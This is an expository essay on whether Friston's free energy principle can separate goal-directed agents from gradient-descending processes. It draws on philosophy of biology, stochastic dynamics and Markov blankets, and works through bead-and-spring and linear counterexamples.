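# Whether a principled boundary separates goal-directed agents from gradient-descending processes

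## Agents, descending processes and the quantities used to compare them

A goal-directed agent is a system that reaches an outcome by varying its actions as circumstances change. A gradient-descending process is one whose state, or whose probability distribution, moves on average down the slope of some function. A person who crosses a room for a cup of tea looks like an agent, and the tea cooling in the cup looks like a descending process. Since the mid-2000s, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators have developed the free energy principle, a mathematical proposal that describes both in the same terms. It holds that any self-organising system with a suitable statistical boundary between itself and its surroundings behaves as if it minimised a quantity called free energy. This raises the question of whether a principled boundary still separates agents from descending processes,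 and what an agent needs beyond flexible behaviour.

### Fixed ends and fixed paths

The contrast between agents and descending processes predates the mathematics used to compare them. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1918; first published 1890), the psychologist William James described iron filings that fly towards a magnet. If a card covers the poles, the filings press against it for good, and none of them travels round its edge. Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs over it or finds another way to her. His end stays the same while his path can change without limit, whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether that path ends at the magnet is a matter of accident. James made the same comparison between air bubbles and a frog, both under water beneath an upturned jar. The bubbles stay lodged under the glass, but the frog goes the short distance back down to the rim and gets out.

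James took the pursuit of ends with a choice of means as the mark of mind, then reported experiments that challenge this criterion. When acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it away with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. The physiologists Pflüger and Lewes concluded that the spinal cord acts for a purpose, because the frog switches feet, whereas a shotgun trigger that fires one barrel does not fire the other when its own is empty. James declined to say whether they were right, but a frog with no brain meets his criterion either way.

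Later philosophers dropped the reference to mind, and most of them start from the account in Ernest Nagel's *Goal-Directed Processes in Biology* (1977). On this account, as Okasha reports it in *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), goal-directedness comes from how a system's parts are organised, whether or not the system has intentions, and it has two marks. A system is plastic if it can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and persistent if it makes up for disturbances that would otherwise keep it from the goal. The standard example is the water in a mammal's blood, which stays near 90 per cent because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, at rates that change when the animal drinks or sweats.

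A marble in a bowl also has both marks of goal-directedness: it reaches the bottom from any point on the side, and it rolls back if a finger pushes it away. A pendulum in gusty air does much the same, yet hardly anyone thinks either has a goal. Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem in *Goal-directed systems and the good*.

### Descent and surprisal

The marble is also the usual picture of descent, and one line of mathematics covers it. Let x be the state of a system and V(x) a height for each state. The system follows the gradient flow of V if

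dx/dt = −∇V(x),

which means that it always moves in the direction in which V falls fastest, at a speed equal to the steepness. Along such a path V never rises. (A real marble overshoots because it carries momentum, so the equation suits a marble in honey better than one in air.) Cooling tea fits well. If the tea loses heat in proportion to the gap between its temperature and the room's, its temperature follows the gradient flow of a parabola whose lowest point is room temperature. Gradient descent is the same idea in steps: find the slope at the current point, move a little way down, repeat. Engineers train neural networks in this way, with x standing for the network's adjustable weights and V for its error on a set of examples.

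A gradient flow stops in the first hollow it reaches, even if a deeper one lies over the next ridge. The bubble stays trapped because it would have to sink before it could rise to the surface, and no step of the flow makes it sink. The frog escapes by first moving away from the surface. Such a detour is not enough to mark the boundary, because random shaking can carry a marble over a ridge, and very simple machinery can produce a detour. Okasha describes hunting spiders of the genus *Portia*, which go round obstacles and lose sight of their prey on the way, as though they had planned the route. Experiments traced this behaviour to a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in the spider's field of view.

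Shaking also matters because the free energy principle is a claim about noisy systems. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) starts from an equation that adds random kicks to a smooth flow. If many copies of such a system run for long enough, then in the cases the paper focuses on, the distribution of copies over the possible states stops changing. This long-run distribution is the stationary density, p(x). For a marble in a bowl on a trembling table, it is high at the bottom of the bowl and low near the rim. The surprisal of a state is −ln p(x), which measures only how rarely the system is in that state. A state with probability one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and a state with probability one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9.

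For the marble in honey, surprisal again has the shape of the bowl. If the kicks have the same strength Γ everywhere, the stationary density is proportional to e^(−V/Γ), so the surprisal equals V/Γ plus a constant. Apart from the kicks, the marble therefore moves down the gradient of its own surprisal, and it would do so in a bowl of almost any shape. Much of the later argument builds on this fact.

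Friston and colleagues split the flow of a system with a stationary density into a part that descends surprisal, a part that circulates along contours of equal probability, and a correction term. The circulating part, called solenoidal flow, neither raises nor lowers surprisal, like a marble circling a bowl at a constant height. This flow keeps the system out of equilibrium.

### Blankets, models and free energy

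The remaining concepts come from statistics. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) uses a small network about a farm, slightly simplified here. This year's soil affects this year's crop and next year's soil. Fertiliser also affects next year's soil, which in turn affects next year's crop.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term Markov blanket in 1988 for a set of variables that, once known, makes some variable of interest independent of everything else in the network. In a network of causes and effects, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. For example, the blanket of this year's soil could consist of this year's crop, next year's soil and the fertiliser. Someone who knows all three learns nothing more about this year's soil from next year's crop. The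 fertiliser is included because it also affects next year's soil, so good soil next year is weaker evidence of good soil now if the farmer spread fertiliser in between.

Friston and colleagues use a blanket to mark where a thing ends. They sort the variables of a system into external states (outside the thing), internal states (inside it), and sensory and active states, which together form the blanket. External states influence internal states only through the sensory states, and internal states influence external states only through the active states. In their account of a single cell, the surface membrane supplies the sensory states and the filaments just beneath it supply the active states. In this literature, a particle is the internal states together with their blanket, whatever the size, so a cell and a person are both particles.

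The farm network is also a generative model, that is, a joint probability distribution over hidden causes (here the soil) and their observable effects (the crop). One can run it forwards to simulate harvests, or reason backwards by Bayes' rule from a harvest to the soil. The backward answer is the posterior, the probability of each cause once the effect is known. In a large model the exact posterior costs too much to compute, because it requires a sum over every combination of causes. Variational inference gets round the sum: take an approximate belief q about the causes and adjust it so as to reduce the variational free energy,

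F = −ln p(effects) + KL[q(causes) ‖ p(causes | effects)].

Free energy, F, is the surprisal of the observed effects plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the belief q to the exact posterior. The divergence measures the mismatch between the two. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, so F is an upper bound on the surprisal. F also equals the average, under q, of ln q(causes) − ln p(causes, effects), so it can be computed from the belief and the generative model without the intractable posterior.

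Suppose, for illustration, that 70 per cent of fields have good soil, and that a good field gives a low yield one year in five and a poor field four years in five. A low yield then has probability 0.38 and surprisal 0.97. A farmer who sees a low yield but still believes there is a 70 per cent chance that the soil is good has a free energy, F, of 1.19. If the farmer revises the belief to the exact posterior, about 37 per cent, F drops to 0.97. After that, only a different harvest could lower F, since a high yield has a surprisal of 0.48. Revising the belief corresponds to perception and changing the harvest to action, and active inference describes both as minimising free energy. The generative model therefore encodes both what the system expects and, because action brings the world into line with expectation, what the system tends to bring about.

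In Friston and colleagues' derivation, the belief equals the exact posterior by definition, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals surprisal.

Variational free energy is different from the free energy used in physics. Helmholtz free energy, E − TS, is energy less temperature times entropy, and it measures how much work a system can yield at constant temperature and volume. Variational free energy has the same form, an expected energy minus an entropy, and Gottwald and Braun attribute the shared name to that resemblance. But its "energy" is a negative log probability, and its entropy measures the spread of a belief about the outside world. Disorder inside the system is a separate quantity and can change in the opposite direction. Friston and colleagues note that minimising variational free energy spreads the belief out but usually makes the internal states more orderly. Thermodynamics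 can therefore explain why the tea drifts to room temperature, but that explanation doesn't show that the tea minimises variational free energy. Showing that would require finding a blanket in the cup and a belief that the tea's internal states encode.

### The principle and its reach

According to the free energy principle, if a system maintains a Markov blanket between its inside and its outside and settles into a stationary density, its internal and active states move on average as though they minimised variational free energy. One can then interpret the internal states as beliefs about the outside and the active states as making the outside fit those beliefs.

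An as-if description predicts what a system does without implying that the system contains the things the description mentions. Gottwald and Braun distinguish this from a process model, which is meant to describe the calculation the agent actually carries out while it reasons. A farmer who does sums about soil and a marble whose motion happens to match those sums could share an as-if description but differ completely in their process models.

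Gottwald and Braun trace the free energy principle to the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that Dayan, Hinton, Neal and Zemel described in 1995, which learns by lowering its variational free energy. Friston applied the idea to the cortex, and his papers of 2006 and 2010 offered it as a theory of the brain. In papers of 2013 and 2019 he extended it to self-organising systems in general. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this general form is almost tautological, and they liken it to the principle of least action in mechanics. It yields a falsifiable theory only when someone commits to a particular generative model for a particular system. The general form also covers everything with a Markov blanket, including pebbles, so the boundary between agents and descending processes became a problem for the principle, which it had not been when the principle was a theory of the brain.

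### What a boundary would have to do

At the least, a principled boundary has to sort the clear cases correctly, and this is harder than it sounds. Nagel tried to shut out the marble by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. Bedau works through six versions of the extra condition and rejects them all:

- Ask for two independent variables, and a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, because temperature changes its length.
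- Ask for two independent restoring forces, and a steel bob above a magnet has them.
- Ask that the forces work in coordination, and the kidneys and muscles drop out along with the magnetic pendulum, since each responds only to the water in the blood.
- Ask for disturbances that are independent of the corrections, and most real goal-directed systems fail, because matching one to the other is exactly what they do.
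- Ask that the match come from the way the system is built, as in the governor of a steam engine, and the marble is back in, since it too stops returning once the bowl is in pieces.
- Ask for a long and indirect causal chain between disturbance and correction, and Bedau obliges with a pendulum whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Bedau thinks the marble is not goal-directed because its return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good. If a marble and bowl served as a creature's organ of balance, they would be part of a goal-directed system, although the marble would roll exactly as before. If he is right, no quantity that depends only on dynamics, such as surprisal, can separate agents from gradient-descending processes. Separating them would also require saying which things have interests. Bedau thinks that water is good for a plant but not for the whirlpool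 in a draining bath, although the whirlpool needs water just as much, and he admits that explaining why would take a theory of value.

The boundary should also depend on the system, not on the choices of whoever describes it. Bedau gives good reasons to reject the idea that a marble has no goal because no one cares where it ends up. There are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and a person who cares a great deal about a marble does not thereby give it a goal. Okasha is less confident that the boundary is objective. He points out that goal-directed processes vary widely, and that knowing how a tadpole becomes a frog tells a biologist nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. People also see purpose too readily, from childhood on, so perhaps these processes have in common only the reaction they provoke in us. He thinks the objective view is defensible only if the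 processes share some internal feature, and his best candidate is an inner representation of the end state that helps to bring the process about. The free energy principle treats internal states as encoding beliefs, which might seem to meet this condition, but it does so for everything with a Markov blanket, so this feature does not distinguish goal-directed systems from other systems with blankets.

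Finally, the boundary should classify hard cases, or at least provide a reason for how it classifies them, because a criterion that only separated people from pebbles would repeat what everyone already believes. The boundary need not be sharp. Okasha points out that borderline cases between real and as-if intentions do not eliminate the clear cases on either side, and the same is true of this boundary.

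Seven cases make a fair test, and three of them are clear. A pebble keeps its shape and its edge for a very long time while doing almost nothing. Cooling tea descends a gradient, and its end point shifts with conditions, as James observed of inorganic things. If someone opens a window, the tea settles at a lower temperature. A person who plans compares actions by what each would lead to, and may walk away from the tea to fetch the milk. Active inference scores such actions with a quantity called expected free energy.

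The other four cases are harder to classify. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees through cold nights and open doors, so it has both of Nagel's marks, but somebody else chose the temperature. A neural network's training run is literally gradient descent, since the program computes the slope of an error and steps down it, yet it can produce a network finely adjusted to its task. The trained network is a separate case from the run that produced it. Natural selection also produces finely adjusted organisms, and biologists have generally accepted that the organisms pursue goals while denying that selection does. A bacterium swims towards oxygen, which the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr counted as goal-directed because an evolved genetic program guides it. Okasha doubts that a genome is a program in any useful sense. Seen from the outside, the bacterium is climbing a gradient, much as the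 marble rolls down one.

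## What the mathematics proves about any system with a Markov blanket

The argument for the free energy principle is fairly short, and most of its steps are standard statistical physics. It starts with a system that moves partly at random and assumes that the system has a stationary density and a Markov blanket. The conclusion, called the free energy lemma, is that on average the internal and active states move as though down the gradient of a variational free energy. A bead on a spring can also meet the lemma's conditions, so the lemma does not supply a boundary between agents and gradient-descending processes.

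### Random motion with a stationary density

The starting point is the Langevin equation,

dx/dt = f(x) + noise.

The flow f(x) is the velocity the system would have in state x without noise. The noise consists of rapid random fluctuations with covariance 2Γ. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, Da Costa (2023) describes the flow as what we know about the system and the noise as what we don't. He starts with this description because statistical mechanics does, with classical mechanics as the limit in which the noise vanishes.

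Nobody can predict the path of a single noisy system, but the distribution of many copies follows a deterministic rule, the Fokker–Planck equation:

∂p/∂t = ∇·(Γ∇p − f p).

The term f p carries probability along the flow, and Γ∇p spreads it from states of higher density to states of lower density. The density is stationary if the two terms together produce no net gain or loss of probability at any state.

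The derivation assumes that a stationary density exists. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, point out that the theory takes this as an axiom and explains little about how a system reaches such a state. Friston and colleagues present the assumption as a deliberate reversal, in which they ask what things must do if they exist, rather than what things must do in order to exist, as biologists do. The mathematics therefore can't explain how a cell stays alive. In this form, it also doesn't apply to a drop of ink that spreads forever through an endless sea, because the ink never settles. It does apply to hot tea in a room at constant temperature, even while the tea cools, because the flow is defined at every state, including temperatures the tea would almost never have once it had settled.

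Write ℑ for the surprisal, −ln p, under the stationary density. The flow must then have the form

f = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ,

plus a correction term that vanishes when Q and Γ are the same everywhere. The matrix Q is antisymmetric, which means that swapping its rows and columns reverses its sign.

Substituting the formula into the Fokker–Planck equation shows that it leaves the density unchanged. Since ∇ℑ = −∇p/p, the part −Γ∇ℑ carries probability towards likely states exactly as fast as the noise spreads it away from them. Because Q is antisymmetric, the solenoidal flow Q∇ℑ is perpendicular to the gradient of ℑ, and as much probability enters each region as leaves it.

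Without random fluctuations, and with Q and Γ constant, surprisal changes along a path at the rate −∇ℑ·Γ∇ℑ, which is never positive. Such a system descends in the precise sense that its surprisal never increases as it moves. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) calls surprisal a Lyapunov function, meaning a quantity with this property.

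### Why the gradient form is nearly universal

This is closer to a way of writing down the flow of settled systems than a discovery about what they are like. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) shows that any choice of density, noise and well-behaved antisymmetric Q gives a system that has that stationary density and descends its own surprisal. Conversely, Da Costa shows that any stationary diffusion, the broad class of systems that a Langevin equation with rapid noise describes, splits into a time-reversible part and a time-irreversible part. The slope comes from the density, and the density comes from the flow, so a settled system could hardly fail to descend the slope. Ramstead and colleagues likewise say that writing the dynamics as a gradient flow on surprisal takes "a simple mathematical fact" and does not require the free energy principle.

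Under the formula, two systems can also have the same surprisal at every state but move differently, and that difference might matter. Consider a hypothetical marble in honey that moves in two dimensions, with surprisal ℑ = ½|x|² plus a constant and noise Γ = 1 in every direction. If Q is zero, the flow is −x, directly towards the centre. Stirring the honey adds a rotation about the centre to the flow, at ω radians per unit time. The stationary density is round, so the rotation doesn't change it. The surprisal and its slope therefore stay the same at every state.

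A film of the stirred marble would still look wrong if it were played backwards, because the marble would tend to circle against the stir. Entropy production measures this difference between forward and backward motion, and Da Costa notes that it also gives the least heat the system must give off to keep going. On a circle of radius r, a marble can go round with the stir at rate ω or against it at the same speed. The logarithm of the odds in favour of going with the stir grows by ω²r² per unit time. The average of r² under the stationary density is 2, so the stirred system produces entropy at the rate 2ω², while the unstirred system produces none.

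Surprisal depends only on how often a system visits each state, so it cannot separate a system that burns energy to keep going, as all living things do, from one in equilibrium with its surroundings. Entropy production does separate the two, but it doesn't pick out agents, because coffee under constant stirring also produces entropy. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes cream in coffee stirred this way. The concentrations have stopped changing, yet the liquid still moves in the direction of the spoon.

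The probabilities of whole paths do depend on the stir. When a marble circles with the stir at radius 1, the surprisal of its path grows more slowly than that of the same path in still honey, by ω²/4 per unit time. This difference comes up again in the later version of the lemma, which replaces states with paths.

### From a blanket to a synchronisation map

So far the system has had no inside. Friston and colleagues give it one by restricting which states can directly influence which others, a restriction they call sparse coupling. External states (η) directly influence only themselves and the sensory states (s), and internal states (μ) directly influence only themselves and the active states (a). The sensory and active states together are written b.

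The statistical independence that defines a blanket is a separate requirement. In terms of surprisal, it reads

∂²ℑ/∂η∂μ = 0,

so that the change in surprisal when η moves does not depend on where μ is. For normally distributed states, Da Costa and colleagues show that this amounts to a block of zeros in the precision matrix, the inverse of the matrix of covariances.

Sparse coupling gives this independence only under further conditions, because solenoidal flow can make variables statistically dependent even when neither directly influences the other. Friston and colleagues assume that there is no solenoidal coupling between the internal and active states on one side and the external and sensory states on the other. They also exclude cases in which non-zero terms cancel. Da Costa reports a conjecture that large, nonlinear systems with sparse coupling have the independence anyway, but there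 are only partial proofs. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021) is one of several published challenges to the assumptions.

Given a blanket, each blanket state b comes with a most likely internal state, μ(b), and a most likely external state, η(b). The synchronisation map σ takes one to the other:

σ(μ(b)) = η(b).

Someone who knew σ could work out the expected external state from the expected internal state, but σ does not always exist. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed states, it exists exactly when any two blanket states that lead to the same expected internal state also lead to the same expected external state. In their example of the visual system, many patterns of light on the retina may produce the same activity in the cortex, and σ can still exist as long as those patterns correspond to the same scene. If the internal states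 have at least as many dimensions as the blanket, and the couplings between them are random, the condition holds with probability one.

Such a map requires very little of the internal states. Internal and external states both depend on the blanket, so each carries some information about it, and the map matches them on that basis. The definition doesn't require the system to use this correspondence.

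### The step that turns surprisal into free energy

The lemma needs one more ingredient, a belief for the internal states to encode. Friston and colleagues supply it by definition. They set the belief that goes with the most likely internal state equal to the posterior over external states:

q(η) = p(η | b).

(Their own version conditions on the sensory states alone, a difference that turns out to matter below.) The free energy of the particle is then

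F = −ln p(b, μ) + KL[q(η) ‖ p(η | b, μ)].

Because of the blanket, μ adds no information about η once b is known, so p(η | b, μ) equals p(η | b), which equals q(η) by definition. The divergence is therefore zero, and F = ℑ(b, μ). The internal and active states were already descending surprisal, and substituting F for ℑ in the equation for their flow completes the proof.

Proponents of the principle acknowledge this. Friston and colleagues say that they define the belief "stipulatively", and Ramstead and colleagues call the move from surprisal to free energy "seemingly vacuous", though they think it opens up useful interpretations. Statisticians use free energy differently. When the farmer revised a poor belief about the soil, the surprisal of the harvest stayed fixed, and F fell only because the divergence fell. In the lemma, the divergence is always zero, so a farmer who fitted it would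 never have held the poor belief, and F changes only when surprisal changes.

Friston and colleagues notice the mismatch and ask whether talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that, when the noise is smooth, the most likely paths of the internal and active states solve the equations of a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track something hidden from noisy readings. This correspondence is useful for simulating such a system, but a system can satisfy a filter's equations without containing any part that computes them, just as a planet satisfies Newton's equations without computing them.

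Some of the principle's defenders claim no more than this. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling*, Ramstead and colleagues describe inference as a "useful explanatory fiction", which the object may or may not entertain. In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2023) use "belief" to mean only a probability density, and they present the principle as a modelling method, not as a claim about what things are. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) likewise writes only that systems that maintain themselves can, under suitable assumptions, "be described as if" they minimise free energy.

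### Three beads that satisfy the lemma

A worked case shows how little these conditions exclude. The example is original and does not come from the literature, although Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the blanket condition with almost the same matrix. Unit springs join three beads in a row, and two more unit springs tie the end beads to walls:

wall – η – b – μ – wall.

Each letter also stands for how far that bead lies from its rest position. The beads sit in a thick fluid, so they carry no momentum, and the units make temperature and friction both equal to one. The energy in the springs is

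V = ½[η² + (η − b)² + (b − μ)² + μ²].

As with the marble in honey, surprisal equals V plus a constant. Expanding V gives no term that contains both η and μ, so the middle bead is a Markov blanket between the outer two.

Suppose the middle bead is at b. The wall and the middle bead pull on η with equal stiffness, so η sits on average halfway between them, at b/2, with a variance of ½. The same goes for μ, so the synchronisation map sets the expected position of η equal to the expected position of μ. The belief that the lemma assigns to the inside is a normal distribution over η with mean b/2 and variance ½.

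Averaging η out of the stationary density gives the free energy of the particle:

F = (μ − b/2)² + b²/2 + constant.

The springs pull on μ with a net force of −2μ + b, which equals −∂F/∂μ. The force on the middle bead is η + μ − 2b. It includes η, which F does not, so we have to average over η. This replaces η with its mean, b/2, and leaves μ − 3b/2, which equals −∂F/∂b. This averaging is a standard step in the theory, which Millidge and colleagues list as the marginal flow lemma.

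The passive bead μ, with its blanket b, satisfies the free energy lemma exactly. If we hold the middle bead at 2, μ drifts to an average of 1, which is also the average position of the hidden bead η. On the lemma's reading, the inside has updated its belief about the outside. If we release the middle bead, it drifts back towards zero, which lowers b²/2. On the same reading, this counts as action because it returns the world to the states that the particle "expects". If someone keeps moving b, μ moves towards b/2, closing the gap at a rate of 2 per unit time. Friston and colleagues describe the general case similarly, as states that look as if they are trying to hit a moving target.

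Even the vocabulary of model-building applies to such a system. Free energy is always the sum of complexity and inaccuracy. Complexity is the divergence of the belief from the prior, which is what one would believe about η without seeing b. Inaccuracy is the average surprisal of the particle's states given that belief. For the beads, complexity is b²/6 plus a constant, and inaccuracy is (μ − b/2)² + b²/3 plus a constant. The bead can be described as trading one off against the other, but the description makes no difference to how the springs move it.

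The system is also at thermal equilibrium. It has no solenoidal flow, no energy comes in, and a film of the beads would look equally plausible played backwards. Researchers write about nonequilibrium steady states throughout the literature, but this part of the derivation doesn't require the system to be out of equilibrium.

Friston and colleagues say that the principle applies to large particles with non-trivial internal dynamics. They require more internal and more active states than sensory ones, so that there are enough internal states to encode the external ones. This may exclude a small system of beads and springs, but the condition is about the number of states, so a larger one can meet it.

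The beads also show that the exact result depends on defining the belief so that it is always correct. Suppose the belief were centred on μ's actual position at each moment instead of its most likely position. Noise keeps μ away from b/2 nearly all the time, so this belief would usually be wrong. Its divergence from the posterior would be (μ − b/2)², which averages ½. The free energy would then be 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2 plus a constant, and its gradient would push μ in the same direction as the springs do, but twice as hard. Ramstead and colleagues, who write free energy with this kind of belief, claim that the two gradients are equivalent only near the most likely state.

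### Adding a fourth bead

The lemma does exclude some things, though not along the line between agents and the rest. Put another bead in the row, so that the blanket has separate sensory and active parts:

wall – η – s – a – μ – wall.

Given both s and a, the expected position of η is s/2 and the expected position of μ is a/2. If s changes while a stays fixed, the expected position of η changes but that of μ does not, so no function can recover η's expected position from μ's. By the condition Da Costa and colleagues prove, this system has no synchronisation map, and the fourth bead encodes no belief about the first.

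Conditioning on the sensory states alone, as Friston and colleagues do in their state-based derivation, avoids this problem. Given only s, the average position of μ is s/3 and that of η is s/2, so multiplying the first by 3/2 gives the second. This is the map the lemma needs, so the lemma holds. Whether these four beads contain a belief therefore depends on which of two published definitions one chooses. The system is only beads, springs and heat under either definition, so neither answer looks like a fact about agency.

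### The version for paths

A stationary density doesn't fit living things well, because they grow, age and don't return to earlier states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) drop it in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* and assign probabilities to whole paths instead. A path's surprisal is low if it follows the flow closely and high if producing it would take a run of unlikely kicks. The most likely path, which they call the path of least action, is the one the system takes when every kick is zero.

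The method treats a path as a single object by describing the system at each moment by its position, velocity, acceleration and so on. These give the coefficients of a Taylor series, so together they fix the path over a short interval. The method needs smooth noise and a flow that does not change during the interval. It is exact if the flow is linear, and otherwise accurate only for short times.

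The rest follows the earlier derivation, with paths in place of states. Sparse coupling and independent noise are now enough to make the internal path independent of the external path once the blanket path is known, with no condition on solenoidal flow. Each blanket path has a most likely internal path. If no two blanket paths share one, it identifies the blanket path, and through it the posterior over external paths. Friston and colleagues again define the belief as that posterior, so the divergence is zero and free energy equals the surprisal of the particle's path. The most likely internal path minimises both. They describe the proof as "straightforward by construction". If the active paths are also independent of the external ones given the sensory paths, the result extends to action.

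In the resulting equation, the internal path moves with its own velocity minus the gradient of free energy. On the most likely path that gradient is zero, so the equation reduces to the path moving with its own velocity. A footnote in the path-based paper describes the longer form as "tautologically equivalent" to the shorter one. The paper keeps the gradient term because it shows the link with Bayesian filters and draws a simulated path back if it strays.

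Dropping the stationary density changes which systems qualify, and the three beads no longer do. The outer beads, η and μ, both pull on the middle bead, b. If b moves to the right, either of them may have pulled it, and learning that μ did not makes it more likely that η did. (The fertiliser in the farm network plays the same part.) The outer beads are therefore dependent given the path of b, although they are independent given its position at a single moment. Da Costa now thinks a boundary should be defined by independence between paths, and by that standard b is not one.

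The four-bead row has a blanket in this sense, because η pushes only on s and μ pushes only on a, but it does not encode a belief. The most likely path of μ depends on the blanket only through 4a − s, while the most likely path of η depends on 4s − a, which cannot be determined from 4a − s. Adding a fifth bead, attached to a by a unit spring and to the wall by a spring twice as stiff, solves this problem. The most likely paths of the two internal beads then depend on 5a − s and 6a − s, which together determine a and s, and therefore the posterior over the path of η.

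A passive set of beads joined by springs therefore satisfies the later version too, but it needs five beads instead of three. The stricter conditions concern how the parts connect and how much the inside can record. Friston and colleagues ask whether the lemma explains internal dynamics or merely describes them. They answer that an observer can measure only the blanket, so one can say only that the inside "looks as if" it were inferring the outside. This seems at odds with neuroscience, where researchers routinely record from inside the skull, although an electrode does, strictly speaking, breach the blanket. Friston and colleagues then divide particles into kinds and use the language of sentience for only some of them.

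### Swapping the inside and the outside

Nothing in the three-bead calculation depended on which outer bead counted as the inside. Exchange the labels, and the free energy of the environment about the system is

F = (η − b/2)² + b²/2 + constant.

The force on η is −2η + b, which equals −∂F/∂η. The force on b, this time averaged over μ, is −∂F/∂b. We can now describe the environment as holding a belief about the bead, updating that belief when b moves, and acting on b to bring about what it expects.

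The symmetry between a system and its environment is general. Friston and colleagues remark that one could repeat their whole derivation after swapping internal with external states and sensory with active states, and describe the outside as tracking the inside in the same way. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues treat a symmetry between agent and environment as an attraction of the approach, and as common to nearly all formal work on complex systems. But the symmetry is a problem for separating agents from other processes. A bacterium and the pond it lives in each minimise free energy about the other, so if minimising free energy made the bacterium an agent, it would make the pond one too.

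The symmetry can fail in particular cases, because a synchronisation map may run in one direction and not the other. In the five-bead system, the two internal beads encode a belief about the single external bead, but the external bead's path records too little of the blanket to encode a belief about them. The direction depends on which side has enough states to record the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, for random couplings, the map exists when the encoding side has at least as many dimensions as the blanket. Surroundings have more dimensions than the organism within them, as a pond does compared with a bacterium, so where the asymmetry appears, the surroundings will tend to encode more about the organism than it encodes about them.

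## Solved examples that the principle fails to cover or covers too easily

A row of beads on springs meets the conditions of the free energy lemma, although it does nothing that an agent does. Other small systems fail to meet them, including some that sense and act much as organisms do. Most of these examples are linear, meaning that each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables that influence it, plus noise. Linear systems can be solved exactly, so the dispute is mostly about how to interpret the results.

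### Why missing links do not make a blanket

Suppose two loaves are baking in an oven whose temperature varies slightly, and only the oven connects them. If the oven is at 180 degrees now and one loaf is cooler than usual for that reading, the oven was probably cooler a few minutes ago, so the other loaf is probably cooler than usual too. The loaves' temperatures are therefore not independent given the oven's current temperature, because both also depend on its past temperatures.

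Write s for the temperature of the oven and η and μ for the temperatures of the loaves, each measured from its average:

ds/dt = −s + noise

dη/dt = −η + s + noise

dμ/dt = −μ + s + noise.

With noise of strength Γ = 1 on each variable, the correlation between η and μ for a given s is 0.2, although neither loaf influences the other.

For a linear system, the formula that splits the flow into descent and circulation becomes

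J = (Q − Γ)H.

J is the matrix of direct influences, and a zero in it means that one variable does not directly influence another. H is the precision matrix, and a zero in it means that two variables are independent given all the rest. Q produces the solenoidal flow. If Q is zero and the noise is equal everywhere, J and H have their zeros in the same places. This is why the middle bead was a blanket. A spring pulls equally on both its ends, so the beads have no solenoidal flow. In the oven equations, the oven heats the loaves but the loaves do not cool the oven, so Q is not zero, and a zero in J no longer guarantees a zero in H.

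Friston's 2013 paper had treated the pattern of missing links, or sparse coupling, as if it made a blanket. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, give an exact counterexample with all four kinds of state:

dη/dt = −η − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise

ds/dt = −s − ⅔η − ⅔a + noise

da/dt = −a − ⅔s − ⅔μ + noise

dμ/dt = −μ − ⅔s − ⅔a + noise.

Every link that the principle forbids is missing. The external state η does not appear in the equations for a and μ, and the internal state μ does not appear in the equations for η and s. Yet the entry of H that links η and μ is −12/85, or about −0.14, and their correlation given s and a is about 0.15. The direct influence of μ on η is zero only because three terms cancel:

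−H(η,μ) + Q(η,s)H(s,μ) + Q(η,a)H(a,μ) = 0.141 + 0.046 − 0.187 = 0.

A blanket would require the first term to be zero by itself. In this example's family of systems, with one coupling fixed, that happens only at a few isolated values of the other. The converse also fails, because the inside and outside can influence each other directly and still be independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues constructed such a case by setting the permitted couplings to −½ and adding the forbidden links, all tuned to about −0.08.

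### Beliefs that fit the lemma without being true

Suppose a system has both the missing links and the independence. Biehl and colleagues show that the original lemma can still fail. In the 2013 version, the belief about the outside depends on the actual internal state μ. Their simplest counterexample has one influence in it:

dη/dt = −η + a/2 + noise.

The other three variables each drift back to zero on their own, with noise. The active state moves the external state, and no other variable affects the internal state.

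For a given a, the external state is normally distributed with mean a/4 and variance 17/16. The lemma requires the flow of a, which is −a, to equal the downward slope of free energy with respect to a. Surprisal alone already has that slope, so the divergence between the belief and the posterior must not change with a. But the posterior changes with a, and the belief depends only on μ, so no choice of belief can keep the divergence constant and satisfy the lemma.

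Later versions attach the belief to the most likely internal state instead. In this example, that state is zero whatever the blanket does, while the most likely external state is a/4. No function can map a constant zero to every value of a/4, so there is no synchronisation map, and the later versions exclude the system for a different reason.

Another of their examples satisfies the lemma, with an absurd result. It is the row of four beads, wall – η – s – a – μ – wall, with springs half as stiff. Given the blanket, η has mean s/2 and variance 1. Now assign the particle a belief with variance 1 and a fixed mean m, which never responds to anything. Its divergence from the posterior is

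½(m − s/2)².

This expression contains neither a nor μ, so it adds nothing to the slopes in the lemma. The internal and active states descend the resulting free energy as the lemma requires. With m = 1,000, the divergence at s = 0 is 500,000, and the belief will never improve. Biehl and colleagues conclude that even where free energy descent occurs, it doesn't show that the internal states have solved an inference problem.

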